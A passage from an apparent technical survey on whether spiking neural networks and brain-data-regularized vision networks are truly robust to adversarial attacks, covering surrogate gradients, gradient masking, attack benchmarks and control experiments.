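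The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the surrogate slope peaks at the threshold. With $\alpha = 2$, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.29 half a unit away. With $\alpha = 20$, it is 10 at the threshold but only 0.04 half a unit away.

A sharp surrogate is closer to the true step, but it gives nearly zero gradient for neurons away from the threshold, including some that a few more attack steps could push across it. Leaving most neurons out of the gradient weakens PGD, although making the gradient equally small everywhere would not. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on these networks that had to flip input spikes at random whenever the entire gradient was zero.

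Attackers can choose any surrogate, but they often reuse the one from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make a network seem robust when the attack is just ineffective. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) compared several surrogates under AutoPGD and found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success. The arctangent usually worked best, and on ImageNet the attack using it fooled a SEW-ResNet, a spiking residual network, every time.

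*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNets resist attacks about as well as several published defenses. It attributes this to sparse gradients, with substantial sparsity at the neurons and pooling layers inside the residual blocks, and suggests that they make adversarial perturbations harder to find. That explains why the attack was less effective, but gradient masking would produce the same result.

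A simple precaution is to attack each image with several surrogate gradients and count it as safe only if every attack fails. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023) used such an ensemble attack and found that changing the surrogate's shape or sharpness could produce stronger attacks than reusing the one from training.

### Attacks through time and through firing rates

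The standard attack unrolls the network and follows gradients backward through every time step, applying the surrogate at each possible spike. Bu and colleagues proposed a shortcut based on firing rates. For neuron $j$ sending spikes to neuron $i$, their attack uses

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial I_i}\,\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial r_j}$$

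where $r$ is a firing rate and $I_i$ is the neuron's average input. The middle term still needs a surrogate, because the true rate rises in steps. Bu and colleagues replaced the staircase with two straight lines. For the example neuron above, with their settings, the slope is 0.2 up to an input of 0.1 and about 0.52 from there to an input of 2. The attack therefore gets a signal at an input of 0.3, where the neuron's real response is flat.

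The table gives their attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, at 8/255. Both networks are VGG-11s without leak that run for 16 time steps. PGD took five steps.

| Input | Attack | Gradient through time | Gradient through rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | FGSM | 85.3 | 92.4 |
| Direct | PGD | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Poisson | FGSM | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Poisson | PGD | 51.9 | 57.1 |

With direct input, the choice of gradient affected the success of single-step attacks, but five-step attacks with either gradient fooled the network almost every time. The Poisson network seems much more robust, but five-step PGD did less damage to it than single-step FGSM, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Running the network for longer averages out some of the randomness, and when Bu and colleagues doubled the run time during the rate-based FGSM attack, the attack's success rate rose from 58.0 to 60.5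 percent.

The rate-based attack loses its advantage in longer runs. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of AutoPGD at 8/255 against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded 75.4 percent of the time with the gradient through time and 63.9 percent with the rate-based gradient. They suggest that rate-based attacks had looked better because earlier tests stopped after ten steps or fewer, when those attacks may only have been increasing the loss faster. Özdenizci and Legenstein's results are consistent with this. One of their networks kept 26.5 percent accuracy under a 20-step rate-based attack and 19.7 percent under their attack ensemble.

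### How much robustness disappears under a better attack

Wang and colleagues then built a surrogate that adjusts itself. During the attack, it keeps a running average of how far each neuron's voltage is from the threshold, separately for each image and time step, and sets

$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\text{average of } |u-\theta|}$$

The constant $\omega$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and vanishing gradients. If $\omega$ is 3, a neuron that is typically 0.1 from the threshold gets a sharpness of 30, while one that is typically 1 away gets a sharpness of 3. The complete method also adds a small allowance for variation in the distance. Wang and colleagues paired this surrogate with a version of PGD that uses momentum, adapts the step size for each pixel value, and caps every step.

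The next table shows attack success rates against CIFAR-10 networks with LIF neurons, direct input and four time steps. All were trained on adversarial examples and attacked with the same perturbation budget, 8/255. The standard attack runs 100 steps of AutoPGD, backpropagating through time with the surrogate gradient used in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
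|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 78.7 | 75.4 | 88.4 |
| Adversarial, regularized weights | 80.0 | 70.8 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial, sparse gradients | 77.9 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| TRADES | 81.1 | 66.3 | 79.6 |

For the first two networks, the share of attacks that failed fell by more than half. Sparse-gradient training still gave the lowest attack success rate, so it may provide some real protection, but its rate also rose the most between the two attacks. None of the final figures is a firm measure of robustness, because attack success was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps.

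A tester with limited time can try several fixed values of the sharpness $\alpha$ and find much of the weakness that attacks using the training surrogate miss. On the first network, the new version of PGD succeeded 75.1 percent of the time with the training surrogate, 84.0 percent with the best fixed sharpness, and 88.4 percent when it adapted the sharpness to each neuron.

The most extreme case was the parallel spiking neuron, a newer design with no fixed threshold or reset. Existing gradient methods fooled an adversarially trained network of these neurons 43 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the method, while the adapted attack succeeded 98.6 percent of the time. The weakest existing method, which combines rates and timing, used equations derived for a different type of neuron.

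Poor surrogate gradients also undermine adversarial training, as the jumps in k-winners-take-all did. Wang and colleagues note that current methods usually train against five to ten steps of PGD with the ordinary surrogate, but their results show that this attack is far from the worst case.

### What spiking contributes by itself

*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) popularized the claim that spiking networks are inherently robust. It compared them with non-spiking networks and credited their greater robustness to Poisson encoding and the neurons' nonlinear response. It also examined the effect of the neurons' leak.

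Later tests found little benefit from the leak. Bu and colleagues trained six spiking VGG-11 networks, with values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1, and a non-spiking network with the same architecture and rounded activity. Under FGSM through time, the spiking networks were about as easy to fool as the non-spiking one. Under the rate-based version, all six were easier to fool. This is the closest available comparison at equal size, and it found no advantage for spiking, though it used only a single-step attack. In Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the adapted attack succeeded 90.5 percent of the time without leak and 88.4 percent with it. A second version of the leaky neuron lowered the success rate to 82.4 percent, so the details of the neuron can matter more than whether it leaks.

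Doubling the time steps from four to eight reduced the adapted attack's success from 88.4 to 79.7 percent, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. If coarse rounding were the source of robustness, the attack should have become more successful, since more steps allow finer rates. A longer chain may also make the gradient less accurate. Without adversarial training, the number of steps made no practical difference in *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), where spiking VGG-11 networks with two, four and eight steps had accuracies of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 percent under PGD at 8/255.

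Poisson encoding has held up best. Wang and colleagues' strongest attack, even with EOT, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time against an adversarially trained network with Poisson input, compared with 88.4 percent for direct input. Clean accuracy was also lower with Poisson input, at 71.8 percent compared with 78.7. The attack on the Poisson network ran for 50 steps instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference in attack success. Any remaining difference probably comes more from the noise than from the spikes, and a non-spiking network with the same random input would be the right control. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same trade-off by making the amount of input randomness adjustable, to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

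### What added training contributes

Adversarial training accounts for more of the published robustness than spiking does. In 2022, Jianhao Ding and colleagues introduced regularized adversarial training, which combines adversarial examples with a penalty on weights that would amplify small changes in the input. Jiang and colleagues compared it with their own method on CIFAR-10, using VGG-11 networks with eight time steps. They tested the networks against perturbations of up to 8/255, with seven steps for PGD, but their adversarial training used two steps and perturbations of up to 2/255. The results are percentages of images classified correctly.

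| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized weights only | 92.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 |
| Regularized weights, adversarial training | 91.4 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| MPD-SGR | 91.6 | 47.6 | 20.6 |
| MPD-SGR, adversarial training | 90.7 | 59.3 | 33.4 |

The spiking network with regularized weights failed on 99 percent of images under PGD until it also had adversarial training. Özdenizci and Legenstein instead converted adversarially trained ordinary networks into spiking ones. One converted network kept 53.6 percent accuracy under FGSM with the training surrogate, compared with 45.0 percent for Ding and colleagues' network. The converted network's robustness also came at least partly from adversarial training outside the spiking model.

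These accuracies are low compared with those of ordinary networks. The adapted attack succeeds 88.4 percent of the time, so the network correctly classifies at most about 12 percent of images under attack. The non-spiking network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 45.8 percent at the same perturbation budget. The comparison is not controlled, because the architectures and attacks differ, but it gives no evidence that spiking adds robustness beyond adversarial training.

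### MPD-SGR and its tests for masking

MPD-SGR stands out in the table because it reached 20.6 percent under PGD without adversarial training. It adds a penalty on the share of neurons whose voltage is close enough to the threshold to pass on a gradient. If the distance from the threshold is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the surrogate is zero beyond a distance $\gamma$, that share is

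$$\Omega = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu+\gamma}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\gamma = 1$, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 give a share of 68 percent. Moving the mean to −1 and doubling the standard deviation cuts it to 34 percent. Training with the penalty shifted the voltages in this way, lowering the mean and widening the spread.

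A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change in input to alter its output, so the method could make a network more stable. But the penalty also shrinks the gradient that the attack follows, because Jiang and colleagues computed that gradient by backpropagating through time with the same surrogate used in training. Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks had the same problem, and their protection disappeared once other researchers repaired the gradients.

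Jiang and colleagues checked for masking with five tests that Souvik Kundu and colleagues used in 2021 for HIRE-SNN, a spiking network trained on deliberately crafted input noise. They report that MPD-SGR passed all five. PGD did more damage than FGSM, white-box attacks did more than transferred images, and larger budgets did more than smaller ones. The other two results are less convincing. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the budget grew, but a working attack with no limit should reduce it to zero. For the random search test, they did not report a search and instead argued that the test could fail only if gradient attacks found no adversarial examples.

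The MPD-SGR paper also tested attacks that use rate-based gradients. These were weaker, leaving the eight-step network without adversarial training at 27.2 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for attacks that use gradients through time. But the paper did not test AutoAttack or a surrogate gradient wide enough to reach the neurons that training had moved away from the threshold. The best evidence of a real effect comes from random noise, which needs no gradient. On CIFAR-100 images with strong Gaussian noise, MPD-SGR was 53.0 percent accurate, compared with 24.7 percent for the network with regularized weights. This supports a gain in stability against random changes, but the size of the gain against an attacker remains uncertain.

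*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also tries to keep voltages away from the firing threshold and adds noise to the neurons. It reports 40 percent fewer neurons near the threshold and a smoother loss surface. The same wider-surrogate test would help here, with EOT to account for the noise.

### A spiking version of V1

*A Highly Robust Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model Inspired by Biological Vision* (Chen, Huang and Han, 2026) combines spiking neurons with a front end like VOneNet's, but without the simulated neural noise. The front end has 256 channels of Gabor filters, split between simple and complex cells. Three spiking stages follow, named after V2, V4 and IT. Each stage feeds its output back into itself and runs three times.

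On CIFAR-10, the network was 40.2 percent accurate under rate-based FGSM at 8/255, compared with 18.1 percent for a spiking VGG-16. With adversarial training, the figures were 55.6 and 46.8 percent. Its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the VGG-16's without adversarial training and 8.2 points lower with it. Neither the front end nor the feedback stages alone gave a large gain under FGSM, but the two together did.

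These attacks were weak. The longest was four steps of PGD at 2/255 each, which can reach the edge of the perturbation budget only if every step points the same way. The network's gradients must also pass through spikes, six time steps and repeated feedback, any of which could make them too inaccurate for such a short attack to succeed. Noise gave VOneNet most of its protection, so a large gain from a noise-free version needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack that uses several surrogate gradients and at least 100 steps.

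## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

The defenses described so far copy a mechanism from the brain. Neural regularization instead keeps an ordinary architecture and adds a training objective based on recorded brain activity.

After training, the researchers remove any components they added for the brain-matching objective, leaving an ordinary network that runs at its usual speed. Because the network has no simulated noise or settling loop, an attacker can follow its gradients directly, which makes it easier to test than most brain-inspired defenses. A training penalty can still make the gradients unreliable, as happened in Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks.

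### From recordings to a training target

Most studies follow roughly the same steps, which Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) carried out with mice in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*.

1. **Record responses.** Mice on a treadmill saw 5,100 grayscale photographs for half a second each. A two-photon microscope, which detects a fluorescent marker that brightens when a neuron is active, measured about 8,000 neurons in V1 at once. One hundred of the pictures appeared ten times and the rest only once.

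2. **Clean them.** A small convolutional network learned to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Li and colleagues then used the predictions in place of the recordings, and gave less weight to unreliable neurons.

3. **Choose a layer.** They let training choose among five layers of a ResNet-18. It usually settled on a single early one.

4. **Choose an objective.** They penalized the network when two pictures that looked alike to the neurons looked different to the layer, or the reverse.

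5. **Set its weight.** They multiplied this penalty by 20 before adding it to the classification loss.

6. **Train on both tasks.** At each step, the network processed a batch of labeled CIFAR pictures and a batch of picture pairs that the mice had seen. The gradients of both losses changed the same weights. This roughly doubled the training time.

The second step matters because neural responses are noisy. Li and colleagues used the 100 repeated pictures to check how well they could measure the similarity between two responses. Similarities from single presentations correlated at 0.39 with the average over repeats, while those from the predictor correlated at 0.73.

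A predictor can also supply responses to pictures that no animal has seen. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in two awake macaques with fine electrodes, then used a predictor to generate responses to their whole classification dataset. Because the final network learns from the predictor's output, it can also learn the predictor's mistakes.

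Recordings from people are easier to collect but much coarser. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue. Each cube in this study was 1.8 millimeters wide and contained many thousands of neurons. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. EEG shows when activity occurs to within milliseconds, but only roughly where.

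*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) combined existing macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT. The table compares the five set-ups.

| Study | Recordings | Pictures shown | Network and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons per session | 5,100 | ResNet-18, grayscale CIFAR-10 |
| Safarani and colleagues | Macaque V1, 458 neurons | 24,075 | VGG-19, grayscale Tiny ImageNet |
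| Shao and colleagues | Human fMRI, seven visual areas | 9,841 | ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet classes |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG, 17 channels, 10 people | 16,540 | ResNet-50, 1,654 object classes |
| Jain and colleagues | Macaque V1 (166 neurons), V4 (88 sites), IT (168 sites) | 7,250 for V1, 3,200 for V4 and IT | CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 |

### Matching similarities

A network's layer and a mouse's cortex have different numbers of units, and no unit in one corresponds to a particular unit in the other. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pictures with each other. For pictures $i$ and $j$, the similarity within a layer is

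$$S_{ij} = \frac{(f_i - \bar f)\cdot(f_j - \bar f)}{\|f_i - \bar f\|\,\|f_j - \bar f\|}$$

where $f_i$ lists the layer's responses to picture $i$, and $\bar f$ is the average over all pictures. The value runs from −1 for opposite patterns of response to 1 for matching ones. The same formula gives the similarity for the neurons, and the loss for the pair is

$$L_{ij} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\right]^2$$

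The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale. It widens the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 from 0.05 to 0.36 but leaves the gap between 0 and 0.05 almost unchanged.

For example, two neurons might fire 8 and 6 times for a picture of a fence, 6 and 8 times for a row of tree trunks, and once each for a cloud. Each neuron averages 5, so the centered responses are (3, 1) for the fence, (1, 3) for the trunks and (−4, −4) for the cloud. The cosine similarity between the fence and the trunks is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6.

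Now suppose two units in the network respond with (8, 4), (4, 8) and (3, 3). Each unit's average is also 5, so the centered responses are (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−2, −2).

| Pair | Neural similarity | Network similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, trunks | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.92 |
| Fence, cloud | −0.89 | −0.45 | 0.93 |
| Trunks, cloud | −0.89 | −0.45 | 0.93 |

The first pair gets the largest penalty because the network's responses to the two striped pictures are opposite, while the neurons' responses are similar. Training would move the network's responses to the fence and the trunks closer together and move both away from its response to the cloud. A set of 5,000 pictures has about 12.5 million such pairs.

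Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used a related objective called centered kernel alignment in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. This objective compares the two full sets of similarities at once and equals 1 when they match up to an overall scale.

### Predicting the responses

The other main objective asks the network to predict the activity itself. Researchers attach a readout, usually a weighted sum of a layer's features, and penalize its errors:

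$$L_{\text{neural}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|W z_i + b - y_i\right\|^2$$

$z_i$ is the layer's features for picture $i$, $y_i$ is the recorded or predicted brain response, and $W$ and $b$ are learned along with the rest of the network. Safarani and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, and the EEG team used versions of this method.

Li and colleagues consider the readout a looser constraint than a similarity loss, because its weights can make up for differences between the network's features and the brain's. For example, a layer might have one feature that follows coarse edges and another that reacts strongly to fine pixel patterns. A readout can predict a V1 neuron's response from the first and give the second a weight of zero, which leaves the fragile feature in the network for the classifier to use. A similarity loss includes both features, so it also constrains the second to some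 extent.

Neither objective can detect a feature that is inactive on ordinary pictures and responds only to an attack. The animals in these studies saw no adversarial images, and the losses use only responses to unaltered pictures. Any protection therefore has to generalize from those pictures to slightly altered versions of them.

Safarani and colleagues showed that this method can pass on robustness that the target already has, at least for ordinary image damage. They trained a network on clean and corrupted pictures, froze its early layers and fitted a readout from them to V1 responses. They then used the readout's output on clean pictures as a training target for a new network. The new network never saw a corrupted picture, but in most cases it handled corruptions nearly as well as the first. An obvious next test would be to adversarially train the first network and measure the new network's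 accuracy under attack.

### Balancing the two losses

Too small a weight on the neural loss has no effect, and too large a weight can hurt classification. Li and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues, chose a fixed weight by trying several. Safarani and colleagues let training set the balance, by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n$$

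The network adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ during training. For a given neural loss, the best value of $\sigma_n^2$ equals that loss. If the loss is 0.04, its weight is 1/(2 × 0.04) = 12.5, and if the loss falls to 0.01, the weight rises to 50. Each weighted term therefore settles at one half, so neither task dominates the other. The EEG team used nearly the same formula.

This is convenient, but equal contributions may not give the most robust network. A designer who cares about attacks should still try several fixed weights and measure robust accuracy for each.

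### How much robustness the attacks found

For each of 1,000 test pictures, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that caused an error. They reported the median size of these changes rather than accuracy at a fixed budget. The median L-infinity change was 0.0025 on the 0-to-1 scale without regularization, 0.0034 with the mouse data, and 0.0030 in a control with shuffled similarities. They give 0.029 for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

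In brightness steps, these figures are about 0.64 for the ordinary network, 0.87 for the mouse-regularized one and 7.4 for the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 1/255, an attacker could fool the mouse-regularized network on more than half of the pictures. The figure of 7.4 fits the 45.8 percent accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured at 8/255, since the median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50 percent. The adversarially trained network may have used color pictures, so its comparison with the mouse-regularized one isn't exact, but the gap is more than eightfold, which is too large for color to matter much.

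The attacks were thorough for 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Li and colleagues ran PGD with seven step sizes and up to 200 steps. For L2, they used an attack that follows the network's decision boundary. The median L2 change rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

They later tested newer versions of the networks against more attacks and again found robustness gains under several norms. They argue that gradient masking is unlikely because attacks measured by the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) worked equally well on every network, but a caption in the same paper lists L0 among the norms with gains. All the attacks also relied on gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful addition.

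Shao and colleagues ran the widest set of tests. They trained one network for each of seven areas along the human visual pathway, from V1 to a region called TO on the side of the brain. All seven resisted PGD better than the unguided network and the control networks. The gain was smallest for V1 and V2, larger for V4, and largest for TO. This broad pattern also held under AutoAttack, FGSM and two L2 attacks, and to a smaller degree on CIFAR-100.

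AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the ranking. The size of the gain is harder to judge, because Shao and colleagues divide each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. A network that falls from 80 to 40 percent scores 50 percent on this measure, while one that falls from 60 to 33 percent scores 55 percent, even though it classifies fewer attacked pictures correctly. Several of their comparisons use perturbation budgets of 0.007 to 0.011 (about 1.8/255 to 2.8/255), below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet.

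The EEG team trained 24 versions of the network, which differed in how they predicted EEG and which layers they used, and repeated each with data from ten people and three random starts. Averaged over the larger attack budgets, the best version gained 8.0 percentage points in plain accuracy under L2 PGD, 4.4 under L-infinity PGD and 7.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small L2 change that causes an error. A simple version that used only the last block of layers gained 1.2 to 1.9 points.

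Guo and colleagues call the gains modest but surprising given "the high strengths of the attacks." The attacks were not very strong by the usual standards. Their largest L2 budget for PGD was 1.0, which is about two thirds of a brightness step if the attacker spreads it evenly over a 224-pixel color image. Seven of the ten L-infinity budgets they averaged over were at most about a quarter of a brightness step. They ran PGD for 40 or 50 iterations and did not use AutoAttack.

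| Study | Attacks | L-infinity budgets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PGD, boundary attack and others | None fixed; smallest successful change | No |
| Shao and colleagues | PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and others | A range that includes 1.8 to 2.8/255 | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | PGD, Carlini–Wagner | Mostly below 1/255 | No |
| Safarani and colleagues | None; 14 corruptions | – | No |
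| Jain and colleagues | None; 19 corruptions | – | No |

None of the three attack studies in the table used an attack designed for the defense it tested. This matters less here than it did for k-winners-take-all or feedback networks, because these defenses have no special component that an attack must get around. Long PGD runs with restarts, plus AutoAttack at 4/255 or 8/255, would settle most of the doubt.

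Dapello and colleagues' study of IT agrees with the fMRI results. They started with CORnet-S, an ImageNet-trained network with stages named after the visual areas, and trained its IT stage to match electrode recordings from macaques. They found that the network then matched IT better, even for animals and pictures it had not trained on, and resisted white-box PGD attacks better.

Guo, Lee and colleagues found that single IT sites in monkeys were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks, which suggests a limit to this approach. If the same is true of the whole population of neurons, even a perfect copy of IT would not beat adversarial training.

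### Results on damaged pictures

Co-training on macaque V1 improved Safarani and colleagues' network on 9 of 14 common corruptions. It helped mainly with noise, blur and digital damage such as heavy compression, and gave no overall gain on weather effects such as fog and snow. The mouse data gave a larger benefit against random noise. At the highest noise level, Li and colleagues' network was about 50 percent accurate, compared with about 20 percent for the ordinary one. Against PGD, the same network gained less than a quarter of a brightness step.

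Jain and colleagues expected that matching V1, V4 and IT together would help more than matching one area. They first used deep canonical correlation analysis, which passes the network's and the brain's responses through small extra networks and maximizes the correlation between the outputs. With this method, matching all three areas gave no significant gain on any of the 19 corruptions, while matching IT alone helped only with pixelation and JPEG compression.

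They then tried two objectives from self-supervised learning, a way of training networks without labels. InfoNCE makes the network's response to a picture more similar to the brain's response to that picture than to the brain's responses to other pictures. VICReg pulls the network's and brain's responses to the same picture together while keeping the features varied and uncorrelated. With all three areas, InfoNCE improved accuracy on two corruptions and VICReg on four, so the choice of objective mattered at least as much as the number of areas. The network was small and only about 45 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-100 pictures, so a larger one might behave differently.

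### Which area, which layer and how clean the data

The fMRI results suggest that later visual areas make better targets. Shao's account of the wider project, *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness with deep learning approaches* (2025), attributes robustness to how representations change along the pathway rather than to any single region.

The ranking may also reflect where Shao and colleagues attached the readout, which was after the last convolutional block for every area. That position suits late visual areas better than V1, which resembles a network's early layers. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2020 study by Federer and others found that V1 data helped when it guided early layers but made the network worse than the baseline when it guided middle or late ones. V1 might therefore have done better in the fMRI study with the readout at an earlier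 layer. Testing each area at several layers would separate the effect of the brain area from that of the layer.

The gain in the EEG results also depended on the choice of layer, with features from the last two blocks giving the 8.0-point gain and the last block alone giving 1.9 points under the same attack. Prediction tracked robustness most closely at electrodes over the parieto-occipital region, slightly forward of those over the earliest visual areas. This fits the idea that later processing helps more, although EEG cannot locate the source precisely.

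Data quality also affects the gain. When Li and colleagues replaced the predictor's output with raw mouse recordings, most of the improvement on noisy pictures disappeared. In the fMRI study, the picture itself accounted for 43 percent of the variation in TO's signal, compared with 29 to 32 percent in the other six areas. TO may therefore rank first partly because its signal is cleaner. Signal quality doesn't explain the whole ranking, because area LO had a slightly noisier signal than V1 and still gave a larger gain. Across four people, V1 and V2 did not give larger gains than the later areas, even where their data were cleaner.

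Dapello and colleagues called for larger recordings, which might help, but the 2026 studies have not yet provided them. Jain and colleagues reused older data from 166 V1 neurons, fewer than the 458 in Safarani and colleagues' data. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) analyzed the existing fMRI-guided networks and found that a preference for coarse detail explains little of their robustness advantage.

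### Loss weight and clean accuracy

Li and colleagues tested networks trained with neural-loss weights from 0 to 32 on noisy pictures. A weight of 2 made almost no difference, and accuracy rose steadily with larger weights. They tested only two or three networks at each weight and did not repeat the comparison under adversarial attack, so the best weight for resisting attacks is unknown.

Jain and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best accuracy on clean validation images. This protects clean accuracy, but it may pass over a weight that gives more robustness with only a small loss of clean accuracy. In a fairer search, the designer would decide how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose, then pick the most robust network within that limit.

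Li and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy in their main experiment as small. The published scores for the fMRI-guided networks are divided by clean accuracy, so they cannot show the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Replications should report both accuracies side by side, for the same network and the same weight.

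## Checking whether the brain data itself made the difference

When a network trained on brain recordings resists adversarial attacks better than an ordinary one, the recordings may have contributed little to the improvement. Training on them also adds a second objective, and often extra images, either of which could change the network's robustness.

A second objective can help without carrying any information about the brain. A layer that has to satisfy two losses has less freedom to use faint patterns that happen to predict the training labels, so its output may change less when the image changes slightly. The objective may also favor low spatial frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and dark, over the fine texture that many attacks use. Or it may simply slow down learning. If a layer's output is normalized, only the direction of its weights $w$ matters, and one training step turns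 that direction by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the second loss makes the weights twice as long, the same learning rate has a quarter of its former effect, whatever the targets were.

### Controls and what they rule out

A control network goes through the same training with a different target in place of the brain data. Each row of the table lists one such target and the explanation it tests.

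| Control | If real recordings still do better, the gain is not just due to |
|---|---|
| Real responses assigned to the wrong pictures | The overall statistics of the responses |
| Random numbers | Having a second objective and extra pictures |
| Responses of an ordinary or untrained network | Having a target that fits the pictures |
| Similarities between the pictures' pixels | Resemblances already present in the raw pictures |
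| Blurred pictures and no second objective | A preference for coarse detail |
| Any of these, tuned to equal clean accuracy | Giving up clean accuracy for robustness |

Most studies compare real brain responses with shuffled ones, which is a weak test. In the earlier example, the shuffled target might require the network to treat the fence like the cloud and unlike the tree trunks. No simple visual feature fits that target, so the network has to memorize or ignore it. Real responses are easier to learn because similar pictures get similar targets. If real responses work better than shuffled ones, that shows the target needs to fit the pictures, but it might not need to come from a brain.

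### What remained after the controls

In the mouse study, Li and colleagues trained one control on shuffled similarities and another on similarities from VGG19, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. They used the VGG19 layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network.

| Target | L-infinity, in brightness steps | L2 |
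|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 features | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Shuffled targets produced about half of the gain. The mouse data's advantage over them was a tenth of a brightness step, or 0.02 in L2 length. The VGG19 features did no better than shuffled targets, even though they corresponded to the pictures. VGG19 is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so copying it may pass on some of its weaknesses. A robust artificial network would be a stronger comparison for the mouse data.

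The predictor that cleaned the mouse recordings was heavily regularized, so it may have added smoothness as well as removing noise. Li and colleagues did not attack a network trained on the raw recordings, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues used V1 recordings from three anesthetized monkeys to train a small network on CIFAR-100. The recordings raised clean accuracy from 47.4 to 52.3 percent, but a network trained with shuffled recordings came within 0.4 points of that. Any difference between the two networks under attack is therefore unlikely to reflect their small difference in clean accuracy.

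The network trained on correctly matched recordings was more robust than the one trained on shuffled recordings, but the only attack was single-step FGSM. Pirlot and colleagues also trained networks with random targets, some with the mean and spread of the V1 data and some from a standard normal distribution. All of these networks were more robust than the ordinary network at low attack strengths, and those trained with standard normal targets overtook those trained with real recordings at high ones.

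In the EEG study, Guo and colleagues used shuffled EEG and two kinds of random numbers as controls. All three controls gave some robustness, but real EEG gave the most. They conclude that "the mere statistics of the signal" also helped. They present this comparison for the architecture, out of 24, that had gained the most from real EEG, a choice that slightly favors the real data.

Guo and colleagues also found that networks that predicted EEG better tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 across 720 networks. This is weaker evidence than a control because the networks differed in which layers they used and how they read out the EEG. Two architectures predicted EEG almost equally well, with correlations of 0.296 and 0.291 between predicted and real signals, but the first gained 8.0 points under L2 PGD and the second gained 2.9.

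Shao and colleagues compared their fMRI-guided networks with controls trained on random targets or on shuffled responses from V1 and from TO, the brain area that gave the largest gain. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that the guided networks consistently did better than all of these controls. The difference between V1 and TO is more informative, because both areas supply real responses to the same pictures and a generic benefit of training on two tasks would not favor TO. However, TO's advantage might come from a cleaner signal or a better-suited readout layer, and none of the controls used a target that matched the pictures but did not come from a brain.

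Dapello and colleagues' IT-trained network matched IT better even for animals and pictures not used in training, but this does not show that what it learned about IT made it more robust.

### Replacing the mouse with pixels

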